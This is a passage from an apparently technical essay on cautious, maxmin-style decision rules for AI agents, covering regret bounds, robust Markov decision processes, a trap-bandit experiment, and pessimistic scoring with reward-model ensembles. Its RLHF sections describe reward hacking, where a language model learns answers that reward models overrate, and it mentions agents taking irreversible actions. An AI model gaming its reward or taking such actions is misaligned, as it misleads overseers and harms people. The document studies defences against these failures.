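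Suppose the questioner starts predicting the answers, so that bets win only a quarter of the time. The first hypothesis applies to every round, so one long losing run is enough to refute it. Even if the learner checks every possible run of rounds and allows only a 1% chance of a false alarm in 2,500 rounds, it stops betting after about 150 bad rounds and loses about $70. The Bayesian agent lost roughly $530 in the same situation.

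### Regret against a guarantee

Let $h(x)$ be the credal set that hypothesis $h$ assigns to action $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward when the outcome is $y$. The hypothesis's maxmin value is

$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} E_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

The benchmark is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. In the questioner's game only the second hypothesis is true, so the benchmark is zero and the learner's regret is about $20. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because its average reward then ends up at least about as high as the benchmark.

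Researchers who study adversarial environments more often compare the learner with the best action in hindsight, the single action that would have earned the most against nature's actual choices. This benchmark is stronger, but it is attainable when there are only a few actions. Exp3, a standard algorithm, has regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$ with $K$ actions and needs no hypotheses, so the weaker benchmark isn't necessary for the questioner's game.

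A weaker benchmark than the best action in hindsight becomes necessary when each "action" is a policy for a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each a left or right turn, and the reward at the end is 1 if all 20 turns match a hidden, fixed code and 0 otherwise. The best policy in hindsight gets a reward of 1 every time. But a learner with no other feedback has to try about half a million codes on average before it finds the right one, and each extra step doubles that number. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* cites a theorem that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

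If the true hypothesis lets nature give any reward, its maxmin value is zero and the learner has no regret from the start. But an agent that never looks for the code also meets this benchmark. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis takes advantage of a friendly environment only to the extent that one of its hypotheses describes how the environment is friendly. Suppose nature always gives a reward of at least 0.3 to an agent that turns left first. If the learner has a hypothesis that says so, its average reward must eventually reach about 0.3. Without such a hypothesis, it might never discover that turning left first guarantees this reward.

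### The cost of telling hypotheses apart

Appel and Kosoy give a general way to tell whether a learner can achieve low regret. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which the computer scientist Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary hypotheses. It measures how much reward a learner must risk losing per round while it gathers enough evidence to tell its hypotheses apart. Leaving out one refinement, it is

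$$\min_{p} \max_{h} \Big\{ V_h - E_{a \sim p}\big[\hat f(a)\big] \;:\; E_{a \sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a) \to h(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

The learner chooses actions at random with probabilities $p$. $\hat M(a)$ is its current forecast of what action $a$ will lead to, and $\hat f(a)$ is the expected reward under that forecast. $D$ is the Hellinger distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the hypothesis's set. The maximum covers only hypotheses within $\varepsilon$ of the forecast, since those are the ones the learner can't yet rule out.

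Suppose action A earns 0.6 under every hypothesis. The learner forecasts that action B will earn 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, but under one hypothesis B earns 1 at least 90% of the time. If the learner always chooses A, it gets no evidence about this hypothesis and could be losing 0.3 a round. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, choosing B slightly more than 9.5% of the time puts the hypothesis outside the limit. Under the forecast, this loses only about 0.01 a round, so the coefficient is about 0.01.

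The refinement reduces the weight of hypotheses beyond the limit instead of ignoring them. Appel and Kosoy prove that if the refined coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the learner's forecasting errors accumulate slowly enough, regret can grow no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can achieve this.

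Their learner gets its forecasts from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a simulated trader who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts fall outside its sets. Another trader profits if the forecasts overstate the reward. This second trader matters because a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if a hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 and an action earns 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the traders' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No trader can then profit indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error.

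Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to tabular robust reinforcement learning, where the learner can list every state and action in a table. Nature picks the next state and reward from a set of distributions at every step. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove a regret bound of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. If there are 10 steps, 5 states and 3 actions, the new bound is about $194\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards so that no policy can guarantee more than 1 an episode, so the bound is uninformative until about 37,500 episodes. It takes 3.75 million to bring the average shortfall below 0.1.

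The algorithm is also too slow to use, because it has to search over policies and hypotheses before every episode. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ here. One exists for a similar game if the learner can see its opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural for an agent that sees only the results of nature's choices.

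### A fast learner for a linear problem

In October 2026, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak found a case where learning is fast. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, which can have any number of dimensions. The reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations that relate the action $x$ to the average outcome $y$:

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0.$$

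Nature can pick any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. For instance, the equations might fix the total water that reaches two towns after the agent sets a gate, but not how the water divides between them.

The learner combines each action and average outcome into one vector, $w = (1, x, y)$. The true equations confine these vectors to a flat subspace, which the learner has to discover from noisy observations. The simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two methods represents what it has learned by an ellipsoid:

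1. Start with a small ellipsoid around the origin.
2. For each action, treat an average outcome as possible if the combined vector lies inside the ellipsoid. If some action has no possible outcomes, choose it. Otherwise, choose the action with the highest worst-case reward over its possible outcomes.
3. Repeat the chosen action $n$ times and average the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt{n}$.
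4. If the combined vector for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid in its direction. Otherwise, leave the ellipsoid alone.
5. Return to step 2.

A small ellipsoid contains few bad outcomes, so the learner begins by overestimating what it can guarantee. Each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In a block without a stretch, the learner had already allowed for the average outcome, so the learner's reward was at least as high as its optimistic estimate. Regret in these blocks is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ a round. Setting $n$ to $T^{2/3}$ balances this regret against the regret from blocks with a stretch, and gives total regret of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms.

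The better method replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty that rises with distance. It also checks after every observation whether the average has become surprising, so a large surprise ends a block after a few rounds. This lowers the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

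Both methods run in polynomial time. The hard step is finding the action with the highest worst-case score. Kosoy and Pathak turn the inner minimization into a maximization, which leaves a single quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints. A known algorithm can solve this problem to any desired accuracy. The explicit regret bound, however, is very loose. With ten dimensions for actions, ten for outcomes and otherwise favourable constants, it becomes informative only after roughly $10^{14}$ rounds. The method may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

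### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that three modest generalizations are NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of them would give us an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

If the actions fill a cube instead of a ball, the best action is at one of the cube's corners, and a 100-dimensional cube has about $10^{30}$ corners. Kosoy and Pathak construct cases where finding the best corner is equivalent to dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard.

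The second change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a list of categories. This matters for AI agents because they often predict which of several discrete things will happen next. The third change lets the coefficients that multiply the outcome depend on the action.

In all three cases, the agent can't efficiently find the best action even if it knows the true hypothesis. Learning can be hard even when finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy. In one example, each hypothesis specifies a hidden group of points, and the best action is to name that group. But nature can show the learner the same network on every round, with every pair of points in the hidden group linked. To earn the full reward, the learner then has to find a fully linked group of that size, which is NP-hard.

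These proofs concern the hardest cases, and typical ones may be easier. But they show that a partial hypothesis can be hard to compute with even when it is short. In all of these examples, a few equations describe the hypothesis completely.

### Planning when the next state is uncertain

The standard model for tasks with many steps is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces each of these probability distributions with a set of possible distributions. The idea goes back to at least 1973, but most current methods build on two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

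If nature can choose separately for every state and action, the worst-case value $v(s)$ of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a reservoir is either full or low, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. When it is full, the agent can release a lot of water and earn 1, or release a little and earn 0.8. The reservoir always stays full after a small release, but becomes low with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 after a large one. When it is low, the agent earns nothing for a day, and then the reservoir refills.

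With small releases, the full state is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 and the low state is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A large release today followed by small ones has a worst-case value of

$$1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 7.2) = 7.84,$$

so the agent makes small releases. An agent that trusted a single estimate of 0.2 would make large ones and expect about 8.47. If the true probability is 0.5, large releases are worth only about 6.90.

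A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing $v$ with the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If both values start at zero, the largest error after 50 passes is at most 0.04.

This works because the set is rectangular, which lets nature minimize the value of each state without affecting its choices elsewhere. A weaker form of rectangularity allows nature's choices for different actions in the same state to be linked, and the agent may then need to randomize. One example in Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, amounts to a daily search for a prize in one of two places. The prize is worth 1 in the first place and 2 in the second, finding it ends the search, and the discount factor is 1/2. Nature chooses the probability that the prize is in each place. An agent that always looks in the same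 place can guarantee nothing, but one that randomizes and looks in the first place with a probability of about 73% can guarantee about 0.85.

### The cost of linking states

Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent makes no decisions. It moves between places and earns 1 whenever it is at home. Nature picks the probability of each route, but the probabilities of arriving at any one place must add up to one, which links all of nature's choices. Nature can keep the agent away from home longest by sending it on a tour that visits every other place exactly once. Calculating the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, and deciding that is another classic NP-hard problem.

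A designer can't easily avoid rectangularity while keeping the Bellman equation. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that when a non-rectangular model is compatible with such an equation, one can construct an equivalent rectangular set.

But rectangular sets can remove the reason to learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one model, the first action always leads to a reward and the second never does, and in the other, the reverse is true. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent without memory does best by tossing a coin every time, which guarantees about 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see which action works and stick to it, which guarantees about 4.29.

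The memory becomes useless if the true model can change between choices, or if the set includes a third model in which each action works half the time. Adding this third model lowers the worst-case value because it is different from being unsure which of the first two is true. In general, when a rectangular set is closed and convex, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. An agent that only solves the robust Bellman equation will therefore never give up reward to find out which model is right. Learning has to come from outside the set, as in robust bandits, where the agent chooses among several sets.

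For rectangular sets, recent work has focused on how quickly the exact solution can be computed. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) consider sets in which each transition probability can differ from an estimate by up to a fixed amount. They prove that if the discount factor $\gamma$ is fixed, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the size of the problem, not on how many digits its numbers have. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for any rectangular set with flat faces, also for a fixed discount factor. Requiring a fixed discount factor limits these results for agents that plan far ahead, because the running time of most methods grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 10,000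 when it is 0.9999.

### Would a Bayesian agent need less computation?

Exact Bayesian planning is also hard, because the agent has to plan for how each observation will change its beliefs. Suppose the only unknown is the probability that a large release leaves the reservoir low. With a convenient prior, the agent can summarize its evidence by counting how often each result has occurred. Over 1,000 releases there are about 500,000 possible pairs of counts, and the agent needs a decision for each. With six unknown probabilities, there are more than $10^{27}$ combinations of counts.

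There is also no general shortcut. In 1976, Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to find the sequence of tests that identifies an unknown object in the fewest steps on average. This is a Bayesian planning problem with a known prior and no noise, where the only decision is which test to run next.

So a Bayesian agent usually takes a shortcut too. It can replace its models with their current average and ignore the value of learning, which makes planning about as easy as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Or it can draw one model at random from its posterior, follow the best policy for that model for a while, and then draw again. This is called Thompson sampling, and it makes the agent explore without planning to.

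A maxmin agent that plans over a finite list of models needs at least as much computation as an exact Bayesian. If it can randomize, its policy is optimal for a least favourable prior, so it has to find that prior as well as a policy. Maxmin therefore needs less computation only when its set of models is rectangular. A maxmin agent with a rectangular set ignores learning, so the fair comparison is with a Bayesian that also ignores it. That Bayesian needs slightly less computation, because it has no inner minimum to calculate.

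### What large neural networks lack

Nobody can apply these theorems directly to an agent built on a large neural network, first because such an agent has too many possible states. Even a reservoir with 20 gauges that each show one of ten readings has $10^{20}$ states, so the $S^3$ in Appel and Kosoy's bound is $10^{60}$. A language-model agent has far more, because its state includes everything in its context. Such agents can still work because they generalize between similar situations, but the tabular bound does not account for this, and Kosoy and Pathak's linear equations capture only a very simple kind of similarity.

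The theorems also assume an explicit list of hypotheses, one of which is true. A trained network usually supplies one prediction for each input, without a set of alternatives or a proof that the set contains a true one. Most work on robust reinforcement learning fills this gap by considering all models within some distance of a simulator, which works only if the simulator is already nearly right.

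The regret bounds also assume that the learner can start again after a mistake. Each round of a robust bandit offers the same actions under the same true hypothesis, and each episode in Appel and Kosoy's theorem begins from the same state. An agent that deletes a company's records or floods a town can't return to the state it started from. Optimism increases the risk of such mistakes, because the learner deliberately tries whichever action has the best guarantee it hasn't yet disproved. A designer who uses such a learner therefore needs a mentor or a guardrail to rule out irreversible actions first.

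Finally, the estimated minimum is unreliable. Designers often train several networks and act on the lowest of their predictions, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and the worst plausible model may be unlike any of them. Searching for the worst model by gradient descent can also miss it. When either method misses the worst model, it overestimates the minimum, whereas a safety guarantee needs an estimate that is certain not to be too high.

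## Testing the rule and pricing its caution

A designer who can't prove that a maxmin agent will do well can still run it alongside a Bayesian agent in a simulated world and compare their losses. Aryal and colleagues did this in May 2026 with their infra-Bayesian agent.

### The arm that may explode

In the main experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all the agent has to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000.

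Both kinds of agent consider the same models and start with even odds on which arm pays more. The Bayesian agent also has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has none and values each arm by the worse of the safe and risky cases. Both are greedy, so they pick the arm they currently value most. Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents that use Thompson sampling. They measured regret against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

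| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior on risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
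| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of the loss on each pull of the trap. In a risky world, the loss then averages 10 a pull, so the arm with the higher reward before the loss averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. A regret of 9.6 is therefore one pull of the trap, and 960 is a hundred. In a safe world, each pull of the lower-reward arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is 99 of those pulls.

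The infra-Bayesian agent therefore deliberately spends almost all of a typical safe run on the worse arm. When an arm gives a reward, the agent treats this as evidence that the arm may be the trap and switches to the other one. It sometimes pulls the trap while learning which arm to avoid, which explains its own 4% catastrophe rate.

The Bayesian with a 1% prior on risk, by contrast, finds the arm with the higher reward and keeps pulling it until it explodes. Each harmless pull makes the agent slightly more confident that the world is safe. The chance of an explosion within 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, close to the 65% in the table.

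### Where caution starts to pay

Let $q$ be the probability that the world is risky. Choosing the better-paying arm gains 0.4 a pull if the world is safe and loses 9.6 if it is risky, so the two arms are equally good when

$$0.4\,(1-q) = 9.6\,q, \qquad \text{or} \quad q = 0.04.$$

A greedy Bayesian prefers the arm that seems to pay more if it puts the probability of risk below 4%, and the arm that seems to pay less if it puts that probability above 4%. Uncertainty about which arm pays more doesn't change the threshold, because it shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

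An agent that plans for the whole run should accept slightly more risk, because it can stop after the first explosion. Suppose it already knows which arm gives the higher reward and pulls that arm until the first explosion. It gains 40 in a safe run. In a risky run, it pulls the trap about 63 times on average and loses about 609. The break-even risk is then 40/(40 + 609), or about 6.2%.

A designer can also calculate how much reward the cautious policy gives up per explosion prevented, without deciding how bad an explosion is. With explosions left out of the reward, the bold policy earns 40 units more than the cautious one in a safe run and about 25 more in a risky one, and it causes an explosion in 63% of risky runs. If 1% of worlds are risky, the cautious policy gives up about 6,300 units for each explosion it prevents. That figure drops to 1,000 when 6.2% of worlds are risky, and to about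 41 when 99% are. An operator who would give up 10,000 units to prevent an explosion should want the cautious policy even when only 1% of worlds are risky.

### A prior on the wrong side of 4%

The Bayesian agent in the experiment could have matched the infra-Bayesian agent without an accurate prior. With a prior of 10%, it would have underestimated the risk in the mostly risky worlds by a factor of ten and still made the same choices. It would have needed nearly 100 harmless pulls of the trap before its probability of risk dropped below 4%. With a prior of 3%, it would have started out as boldly as the agent with a 1% prior.

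So the experiment is evidence against trusting a prior that might be on the wrong side of the break-even point. This is a concern for rare disasters, because a designer may have no data to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% one. But a designer who has calculated the break-even point can deliberately choose a cautious prior. The Bayesian can also be cautious because the potential loss is large, as Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is. Here, a Bayesian with a 1% prior on risk would avoid the trap if it assigned an explosion a loss of more than 4,000.

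The comparison also favored maxmin, because the set contained the true model and no misleading ones. If the designer had left out the risky model, the infra-Bayesian agent would have pulled the trap too. Adding a false model could have had the same effect. If the set also included a world in which the lower-paying arm has the 1% chance of losing 1,000, that arm's worst-case value would be 0.3 − 10 = −9.7, against −9.3 for the better-paying arm. A maxmin agent that can't randomize would then switch to the better-paying arm, which is the trap in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues motivate their agent by the danger that no hypothesis is true, but this experiment tests only the case where a true hypothesis is given the wrong probability.

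The results for mostly safe worlds also need careful interpretation. The catastrophe rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 runs. If so, the difference between 0% and 1.5% is three explosions, which could easily be chance. The 95th percentile doesn't help, because it can miss the 1% of worlds that are risky. A rough calculation that includes those worlds puts the greedy Bayesian's average regret at about 7, still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 40.

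### Tests on which the rules agree

Aryal and colleagues' second bandit has no trap. Before every pull, something the agent doesn't understand, possibly an opponent, resets each arm's probability of giving a reward of 1. The first arm's probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. Maxmin picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the experiment were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some picked the first arm and risked an average reward as low as 0.3.

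Few Bayesians would choose a prior like that. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a uniform prior over the allowed range also picks the second arm, whose expected value is then 0.6 against 0.5 for the first. Minimax regret picks the second arm too. A better test would use ranges for which the rules pick different arms. If the first arm's range were 0.3 to 0.9 and the second's 0.4 to 0.6, maxmin would pick the second arm, but a uniform prior and minimax regret would pick the first.

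The infra-Bayesian agent never switches in this bandit, even if the first arm always yields more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an opponent could be making the first arm look attractive to punish a switch. If there is no opponent and the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses 300 over 1,000 pulls compared with always choosing the first arm. The Exp3 algorithm would lose roughly 45 by the same measure, ignoring constants.

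Two other experiments check that the program works. On four ordinary bandits, an agent whose set held a single distribution made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a visible $1 behind. If the predictor is right with probability $a$, leaving the dollar raises the expected contents of the closed box by $10(2a-1)$ dollars, so it is worthwhile when $a$ is above 0.55, and the agent behaved accordingly. But the agent knew the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so there was no ambiguity, and a Bayesian whose model lets the prediction depend on its policy would do the same.

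### Learning from a fixed record

Researchers have tested caution on a larger scale in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn a policy from recorded experience and can't try anything new during training. The usual advice is to be pessimistic because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an optimistic agent overestimates actions with little recorded data and can't discover the mistake before deployment. A pessimistic agent subtracts a larger penalty from more uncertain estimates, which is close to scoring each action by its value under the plausible model where it does worst.

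Suppose the true value of every action lies within a known margin of its estimate, and the agent picks the action with the highest lower limit. The chosen action is worth at least its own lower limit, which is at least as high as the best action's. The best action's lower limit is below its true value by at most twice its margin, so the agent loses at most that much. If the record gives the best action's value to within 0.1, the agent loses at most 0.2, however uncertain it is about the other actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with an agent that trusts its point estimates, whose loss depends on the largest error on any action.

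An older result complicates this argument. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied rules that score each arm of a bandit by

$$\text{average recorded reward} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\text{number of recorded pulls}}}.$$

An agent with a negative $\alpha$ is pessimistic, one with zero is neutral and one with a positive $\alpha$ is optimistic. Suppose one arm averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and another averaged 0.7 over four pulls. With $\alpha = -1$ they score 0.5 and 0.2, so the pessimistic agent picks the first arm. The neutral and optimistic agents pick the second.

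Xiao and colleagues proved that all three rules are minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided that $\alpha$ is not too far from zero. They measure regret against the average reward of the best arm. In the hardest problems, regret depends on the arm with the fewest recorded pulls, and no rule can make up for the missing data. Worst-case regret therefore gives a designer no reason to prefer pessimism.

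The rules do perform differently on particular problems. A pessimistic rule does well if the record covers at least one good arm thoroughly, while an optimistic rule does well if the record covers all the bad arms but contains little data on a good one. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem.

They still found a case for pessimism, because a record is more likely to cover one good arm than every bad one. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have long records, the pessimist has a better regret bound than the optimist at least 99.6% of the time. With two arms, each has the advantage half the time. Pessimism is also nearly optimal if one judges regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value. A designer can apply this by asking who produced the record, because the case for pessimism holds when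 the operators were competent but may not when they were careless.

### A Bayesian without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested that distinction in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They first gave agents data on one arm, which gives a reward half the time, and none on a second arm. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tries the second arm. A Bayesian agent tries it briefly after deployment and keeps whichever arm is better. Over 100 pulls, the Bayesian agent lost a little when the second arm was worse and gained a lot when it was better. Trying a bad second arm did very little harm, unlike the trap in Aryal and colleagues' experiment.

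Ni and colleagues then trained a Bayesian agent on 33 datasets of simulated robots, averaging across 100 learned world-models. It had the best average score on seven datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. Overall it trailed the best cautious methods, slightly on one set of walking tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and by much more on a set of maze tasks (28.8 against 64.9).

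Data quality mattered roughly as the theory suggests. The Bayesian agent was among the best methods on five of eleven datasets from poor policies. On datasets from mediocre policies, it was among the best on five of the seven that covered a moderate range of behaviour, but only three of the fifteen that covered a narrow range.

Comparing whole systems makes it hard to separate the effect of caution from the effects of many other design choices. Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for disagreement between models to their own agent and changed nothing else, which better isolates how much caution lowers performance. In these normalized scores, higher is better.

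| Tasks | No penalty | Penalty 0.04 | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, D4RL benchmark (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking, NeoRL benchmark (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the first set of tasks, a small penalty changed the average score little, and a large one lowered it substantially. Some individual tasks still improved a lot. On one hopping task, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty varied from task to task.

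The agent without a penalty still had one safeguard against model error, since it stopped simulating a future once its models disagreed too much. Ni and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, also tuned some settings by checking performance in the true environment, which isn't possible if a bad trial could flood a town. Their scores are averages, which don't show how bad the worst runs were. They suggest that penalties could be reintroduced where safety is critical.

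### Choosing among a language model's answers

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers. The language model may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. A designer who follows maxmin can train several reward models and use the lowest score each answer receives.

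Coste and colleagues compared this rule in 2023 with the average score and with the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the exponential smooth rule again, with $\beta$ in place of $1/k$, so the average and the minimum are its two limits. The variance penalty is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives −0.84, and the variance penalty gives −2.96, far below any score the answer received.

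Hahami and colleagues think taking the minimum is appropriate when a designer expects the reward models to be wrong by almost any amount. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the minimum can do worse than the average if there are too few reward models or their errors are too similar. A February 2026 paper, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, still takes the lowest reward across an ensemble.

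Most recent quantitative experiments use forms of pessimism other than maxmin. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers to each question from a small language model and used a reward model to pick one. They also trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so they subtracted this error from the answer's reward score.

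| Test | Reward model alone, best number of answers | Reward model alone, 512 answers | Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The reward model alone did worse when choosing among 512 answers than among fewer, and adding the penalty recovered much or all of the loss. On GSM8K with 512 answers, accuracy peaked at 81.0% with a penalty weight of 0.8 and fell to 79.8% when the choice depended only on the penalty.

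But on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. Much of the gain on those tests probably came from choosing a typical answer rather than from weighing reward against uncertainty. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

A method closer to maxmin searches for a bad but plausible reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) adjusted a reward model to give low scores to the answers it would otherwise select, while still fitting people's recorded choices. Summaries selected with the adjusted model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for those selected with the ordinary model. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would also exclude good policies.

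### When every scorer makes the same mistake

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models doesn't remove a mistake they all share. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data gave the same answers noticeably different scores, but they can still share a mistake, as can other networks trained on the same data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how little extra judges help when their errors are similar. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

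$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the language model trained on it converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

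Comparing the judges with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that, for any set of scores, if the true quality of some answers were lower than assumed and every judge's error on them were higher by the same amount, the scores and the disagreements would be exactly the same. A designer therefore needs some check from outside the ensemble.

A single outside check isn't enough either, because its own noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks whose errors are independent, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge. Their method measures the judges' errors against each check and keeps only the variation common to both sets of measurements.

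### How language models choose between urns

An agent built on a language model may have an attitude to ambiguity before anyone gives it a decision rule. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested several small open models on a version of Ellsberg's choice, between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most chose the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people do. This preference was not very stable, since one method of steering the models towards sadness moved two of them closer to indifference.

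These choices don't establish that the models follow maxmin. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour is indifferent between the urns, so even a slight dislike of ambiguity, or a habit from textbook discussions of Ellsberg, could produce the same answer every time. A more informative test would make the known urn worse. If a model still chooses the known urn when only 20 of its 50 balls win, it is giving up about ten percentage points in its chance of winning to avoid the unknown one. The experimenters could keep lowering the number of winning balls until the model switched.

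Other evidence of caution concerns known risks. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) had language-model agents set the lowest price they would accept in an auction. Without special instructions, the agents chose prices close to those they chose when told to avoid risk. Neither experiment tested whether an agent behaves the same way during a long task, so a designer should measure how cautious the underlying model already is in the task itself before adding a pessimistic rule.

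### A short test protocol

The trap bandit suggests a procedure that a designer could adapt to other simulated tasks.

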